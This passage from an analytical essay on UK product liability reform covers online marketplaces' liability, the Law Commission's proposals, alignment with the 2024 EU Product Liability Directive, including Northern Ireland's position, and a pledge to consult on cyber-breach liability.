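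The objections also matter less for a marketplace that handles the goods. If it stores the charger and sends it to the buyer, and the Chinese manufacturer has no importer or authorised representative in the EU, the marketplace is liable as a fulfilment service provider, whatever it tells shoppers on its website. If the trader posts the charger from China, the marketplace can still rely on a disclaimer to avoid liability. Article 8 therefore gives marketplaces a reason to leave storage and delivery to the sellers, even though storing the goods would let marketplaces inspect them.

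### Prices, innovation and smaller rivals

The article includes several warnings about making marketplaces liable, one of which is that they would pass the cost on to shoppers. They probably would, at least in part, but people injured by defective goods already bear some of that cost. Liability would spread it among everyone who uses the site.

Dawid, Kashefi and Muehlheusser (2026), in *Platform Liability, Product Safety and Optimal Pricing*, find that platform liability benefits society only when it leads the platform to lower its price. In their economic model, sellers decide how safe their products are, while a monopoly platform sets the price and pays them a commission. Higher demand gives sellers more reason to be careful, so a platform that has to pay for accidents may cut its price to raise demand and, with it, safety. Their examples include Uber, which sets its own fares. On most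 marketplaces the traders choose their prices, so the result is not a good guide to a rule for chargers.

The ten authors found "little to no concrete empirical evidence" for another fear, that liability would discourage platforms from innovating, and thought that conjecture should not decide the matter. But they do not have much evidence of the benefits either. They cite an economic model by Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier to support the idea that liability would make marketplaces screen sellers more carefully. The model gives a plausible mechanism but does not measure any effect.

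The concern about small rivals is better supported. In 2020 California considered a bill that would have made online marketplaces strictly liable, as retailers are. Amazon opposed it at first, then supported it once legislators had revised it to cover other online retailers. Etsy's chief executive, Josh Silverman, objected that the bill could be "crushing to smaller e-commerce players" but only an inconvenience to the biggest. Etsy had an obvious interest in defeating it, but Amazon's change of position is consistent with his objection. The bill failed, as did another the following year, so Silverman's prediction was never tested.

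The ten authors suggest combining liability with policies that encourage competition, but give no details. Parliament could exempt small marketplaces, but their customers would have less protection, and sellers of dangerous goods might move there. Requiring sellers to carry insurance might work better. Amazon already requires this of traders covered by its American compensation scheme.

### Unsafe goods and the separate safety reform

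On 22 October 2026 the consumer group Which? published the results of a search for products with well-known dangers. Walsh reports in *It's time to finally stop unsafe products being sold online* that its researchers found 40 listings that seriously concerned them in just a few hours. These included baby sleeping bags that could suffocate a child, plug-in heaters that appeared to match models with a risk of explosion, and a smoke alarm that had repeatedly failed Which?'s tests. Third-party sellers had listed them on eight sites: Alibaba, AliExpress, Amazon, B&Q, eBay, OnBuy, The Range and TikTok Shop.

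The Which? search shows that marketplaces miss hazards that regulators and researchers have already warned them about. It does not show how common dangerous products are, because Which? went looking for them. Two older surveys give proportions, though only for electrical goods. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, found that 66 per cent of the 250 products it tested broke EU safety rules. Research by the Office for Product Safety and Standards put the figure at 62.5 per cent, with 23 per cent unsafe, according to Electrical Safety First's *Online marketplaces*. Many products that break the rules are therefore not dangerous enough to injure anyone, so the higher figures overstate the number of likely claims.

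Walsh reports that the marketplaces say safety is a top priority and that they have protections in place. In 2021 they told the government that they should not have the same duties as traditional distributors, because their business models vary, some never hold the goods, and many are not based in the UK. The fact that some never hold the goods is a reason to treat fulfilment services differently, but it does not explain why a site that can remove a listing fails to remove one for a product already under an official warning. Ingham (2026), in *MPs press Amazon and TikTok to send witnesses to online marketplaces hearing*, reported that a Commons committee had asked both firms to attend on 3 November.

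British marketplaces have no express statutory duty to ensure the safety of goods that traders sell on their sites, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on proposals to reform the UK's general product safety* (2026). The EU does impose such duties, and the European Commission recently fined Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products properly. In March 2026 the British government proposed safety duties for marketplaces and fulfilment providers, as HSF Kramer's *From passive host to proactive gatekeeper* explains.

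Safety duties could prevent some injuries, but fines for breaching them do not compensate injured people. The ten authors therefore regard regulation and litigation as complementary. The British safety reform might provide both. Sheridan (2026) argues in *Tightening the net* that it may create a new strict liability claim for people harmed by a breach of the safety rules. The claim would arise under section 41 of the 1987 Act, which is in a part of the Act that the Law Commission is not reviewing. If the claim covered the new duties on marketplaces, an injured buyer could sue a marketplace for breaching them, whether or not Parliament changed the rules on defective products.

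### The Law Commission's additions

The Law Commission provisionally proposes to add fulfilment service providers, online marketplaces and UK authorised representatives to the people a claimant can sue. The same three groups appear in Article 8. The ten authors' objection is only about the conditions for marketplaces. The Commission's list of key proposals gives no such conditions, so it does not show whether the Commission has met the objection.

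If the Commission adopted the EU's test of what an average consumer would believe, a British marketplace could use the same disclaimer. The Commission could instead drop that test but let marketplaces escape liability by naming another business. If a manufacturer in China counted, the buyer of the charger would be almost where she is now, but if the business had to be in the United Kingdom, she could sue that business or, if the marketplace didn't name one, the marketplace itself.

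APIL, which represents personal injury lawyers, went further in June 2026 and called for marketplaces to be jointly and severally liable. A buyer could then recover her whole loss from the marketplace and leave it to pursue the others. A disclaimer or another company's name would make no difference. APIL's members would benefit from easier claims, but the proposal would address both of the ten authors' objections. It would also place the heaviest burden on small marketplaces, which are the least able to recover money from a trader abroad.

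Making UK authorised representatives liable would give claimants another defendant in the country, but it could also make it easier for marketplaces to avoid liability. A foreign manufacturer might appoint a small company with a British address and few assets. If a marketplace could end its own liability by naming that company, the buyer might win her case and still receive nothing. The Commission could prevent this by requiring authorised representatives to carry insurance, or by keeping the marketplace liable for whatever they cannot pay.

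## How far the UK should follow the new EU Directive

In April 2024, Fairgrieve and nine colleagues called the United Kingdom's position paradoxical. The country still had the 1987 Act but no longer had any part in revising the EU law behind it. They wrote that Brexit had left the Act unaffected "for the moment". Parliament could end the paradox by copying the 2024 Directive or by writing a better law of its own, and calling the position paradoxical is consistent with either course.

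### What Brexit changed

Brexit changed little of the 1987 Act's wording beyond the importer rule. The bigger change is that new EU law no longer binds Great Britain. British courts also don't have to follow new rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, so British and EU law could diverge even where their wording is the same. West, Rawlinson and Archer (2022), in *Product Liability Post Brexit*, thought further divergence "perhaps inevitable" because the two sides were planning their reforms separately.

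British exporters to the EU will have to deal with the Directive whether or not the UK adopts it. Suppose a Sheffield manufacturer puts a new kettle on the French market in 2027, and it scalds a buyer in Lyon. She can sue the manufacturer under the French version of the Directive. She can also sue the business that imported the kettle into the EU, whose contract will probably require the manufacturer to cover such claims. Even an English court would generally apply French law to her case, because the UK kept the EU's rules on which country's law governs a product claim.

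### Why Northern Ireland must apply the Directive

Northern Ireland follows certain EU laws on goods, including the 1985 Directive, under the Windsor Framework, the UK–EU arrangement that avoids a hard border on the island of Ireland. When the EU replaces one of these laws, Article 13(3) of the Framework applies to the replacement. The Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Directive (EU) 2024/2853* classes the 2024 Directive as a replacement. The British government agrees, and the Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2024) confirms that the Directive will apply to products placed on the Northern Ireland market from 9 December 2026.

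The Stormont Brake gave the Northern Ireland Assembly a possible way to object to the Directive. The Assembly's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* lists it as available in certain circumstances. The Brake lets thirty Assembly members from at least two parties ask the British government to stop a replacement law if it differs significantly from the old one and would have a significant and lasting effect on everyday life in Northern Ireland. According to CMS's *Product Liability Reform in the UK*, the Assembly's scrutiny committee found that the Directive differed significantly but would not have a significant negative impact, so the adoption process could go ahead.

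The Directive needs a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation, to become part of Northern Ireland law. If the instrument came late, a claimant could not sue a private company under the Directive alone, because directives bind governments. Great Britain needs an Act of Parliament to make the same changes.

In its memorandum, the Department for Business and Trade also said it would consider updating the law "on a UK-wide basis". A UK-wide law would leave little room for a distinctive British regime, because Article 3 of the Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. Parliament could adopt the Law Commission's risk-sharing mechanism for Great Britain, for example, but probably could not extend it to Northern Ireland.

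### Damage, time limits and defences

On damage and time limits, the Law Commission provisionally proposes rules close to the Directive's.

| | 1987 Act | 2024 Directive | Law Commission's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric harm | Injury includes impairment of a mental condition | Includes medically recognised psychological harm | A new framework for compensation |
| Lost or corrupted data | No express right to compensation | Compensation, except for data used professionally | Compensation |
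| Property with mixed private and professional use | Compensation only if the property is of a private type and mainly for private use | Compensation unless the use is exclusively professional | Compensation |
| Long-stop | 10 years | 10 years; 25 for latent personal injury; restarts after a substantial modification | 10 years; 25 for latent harm; restarts after a substantial modification by a producer |
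| Defences | Six | Similar, but narrower for software the manufacturer controls | Keep the existing ones, with updates for digital products |

The 1987 Act already covers psychiatric illness, but it is less clear who can claim for it. In negligence, a father who becomes ill after seeing his child hurt can claim only under strict conditions, such as having been at the scene. The Act does not specify whether the same conditions apply if a defective stairgate caused the child's injury. The Commission does not explain in its list of key proposals how its framework would treat his claim. This would matter more if the Act also covered social media design, because many claims about it would be for psychiatric harm.

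The rule on data would help someone whose phone deletes her family photographs after a faulty update. She would still need to show a loss, and under the Directive's preamble she may have none if she can restore the files from a backup at no cost. The preamble also treats leaking data as different from destroying it, so a hacker who only copied her photographs would not have caused this kind of damage.

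Mixed use is common now that many people work at home. If a defective charger destroys a laptop that a freelance designer uses mainly for work and sometimes for films, she gets nothing for it under the 1987 Act. She can claim under the Directive because her use was not exclusively professional. The Directive also drops the old EU minimum of €500 for property claims. The Commission's list does not include the British minimum of £275.

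The defences differ most for products that change after sale. Under the Directive, a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that a product was safe at first if the fault came from software under its control, including an update or a failure to provide a necessary safety update. The Commission wants the existing defences to "continue to work effectively" for digital products, which could lead to the same rule or a weaker one.

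### An illness that appears after fifteen years

Suppose a manufacturer supplies a hip implant in March 2027, and a surgeon fits it the same month. The implant slowly releases a metal that damages the patient's nerves, but she has no symptoms until March 2042.

Under the 1987 Act, her right to claim would have expired in March 2037, five years before she fell ill. Negligence has no ten-year long-stop for personal injury, but she would have to prove fault from records and memories at least fifteen years old.

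If she had the operation in Dublin, the Directive would give her until March 2052 to sue, provided that she had been unable to sue within ten years because her symptoms were delayed. She would also have to sue within three years of learning about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. If she learned all this in March 2042, she would have until March 2045. The Commission's proposals would probably produce the same result in England. Its phrase "latent harm" could be wider than the EU rule, which extends the time only for personal injury.

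A claimant whose illness takes fifteen years to appear might still lose, because the 1987 Act's defence for dangers that nobody could have discovered at the time would survive under the Commission's proposals. The Directive generally allows this defence too. Such an illness is more likely than most to be one scientists did not foresee, so the longer time limit may help fewer people than it seems to. EU countries can exclude the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

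The extension will also not help people who already have implants. Moore and Bohl (2025), in *Drifting apart on consumer protection*, rightly count the 25-year period among the benefits that British claimants will miss. But the Directive does not cover products already on the market, so nobody will need the extra fifteen years until December 2036. If Parliament later passes a similar rule limited to new products, British claimants will wait even longer.

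### The arguments for and against alignment

In response to an earlier consultation, the injury lawyers' association APIL argued that most manufacturers will follow EU standards whatever Britain does, because the single market is much bigger. It said a different British regime would burden businesses and consumers, and might make some products more expensive or unavailable.

Its argument is stronger for safety standards than for liability, because conflicting safety standards can force a company to make two versions of a kettle. A company facing conflicting liability laws can sell the same kettle everywhere, although it has to plan for different claims. The Department for Business and Trade noted that the Directive sets no product standards and found no evidence that it would reduce consumer choice in Northern Ireland, but this was a forecast made two years before the rules applied. Companies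 would still have to pay for separate legal advice and insurance, and HCR Law warned that those selling in both markets might have to comply with two regimes.

The argument about equal protection is harder to answer. In *UK consumers losing out under product liability regime*, Sproul and Gibson (2025), solicitors who specialise in these claims, argue for further reform. A company that sells the same app in Dublin and Liverpool will already have to prepare for claims under the Directive. If it charges the same price in both cities, its Liverpool customers get less protection for their money.

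APIL also wants opt-out group actions, in which one case covers everyone affected unless they choose to leave it. English law already allows these for competition claims. Few people would go to court alone over £200 of lost data, so a new right to compensation might have little effect without some way to combine claims, which the Commission's key proposals do not include.

Freshfields, a commercial law firm that defends businesses against product claims, took the opposite view in its late 2025 response to the Commission's first questionnaire. It warned that "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms" would place significant burdens on businesses and make the United Kingdom less attractive for investment and innovation. The firm was not commenting on the Commission's proposals, which followed in October 2026.

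The argument about investment is weaker than it looks, because a company's exposure to claims depends mostly on where it sells. An AI developer that moved from London to Boston could still face claims from its British customers, and staying in London would not protect it from claims by French customers. Stricter rules might lead some companies to launch later in Britain or not at all. The rules would be hardest on small firms that sell only in Britain and have never had to prepare for claims under the Directive.

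CMS, another commercial firm, says that matching the Directive would avoid trade friction with Northern Ireland, but that lawyers widely expect the new rules to bring more claims, which could raise insurance costs and then prices. It suggests that the government could wait to see how the Directive works in practice during 2027. A year is too short to learn much from the courts, since a product has to go on sale and injure someone before a case can begin. Changes in insurance premiums, or British firms withdrawing from Northern Ireland, would show up sooner.

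Cost is a stronger reason for the UK to be cautious about adopting the Directive's rules on evidence than its rules on damage. Presumptions and disclosure could affect every claim, including weak ones that a company might pay to settle. Compensation for a designer's laptop or a family's photographs would usually be small, and the claimant would still have to prove a defect.

### The Budget promise on cyber breaches

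The government's promise to consult in 2027 on liability for cyber breaches takes up one bullet point in a 166-page Budget document, but Martin describes it as the first formal pledge by a British government to examine the question. Pressure to act came partly from the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. That November, a Commons committee urged ministers to make the voluntary code on software security legally binding, with penalties for companies that ignored it.

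Jaguar Land Rover would not have been compensated even if the UK had copied the 2024 Directive, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover lost production. A householder could claim if she lost her files because a manufacturer had failed to supply a necessary security update. The Budget consultation could therefore lead to liability for much larger losses than the product liability review, and software companies have more reason to fear it. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has already lobbied against shifting liability to vendors, arguing that it would stifle innovation.

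Ministers could extend the security requirements that have applied to consumer smart devices since 2024 instead of relying on compensation claims. Martin reports that officials are expected to keep any new rules compatible with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of global turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's main obligations start in December 2027.
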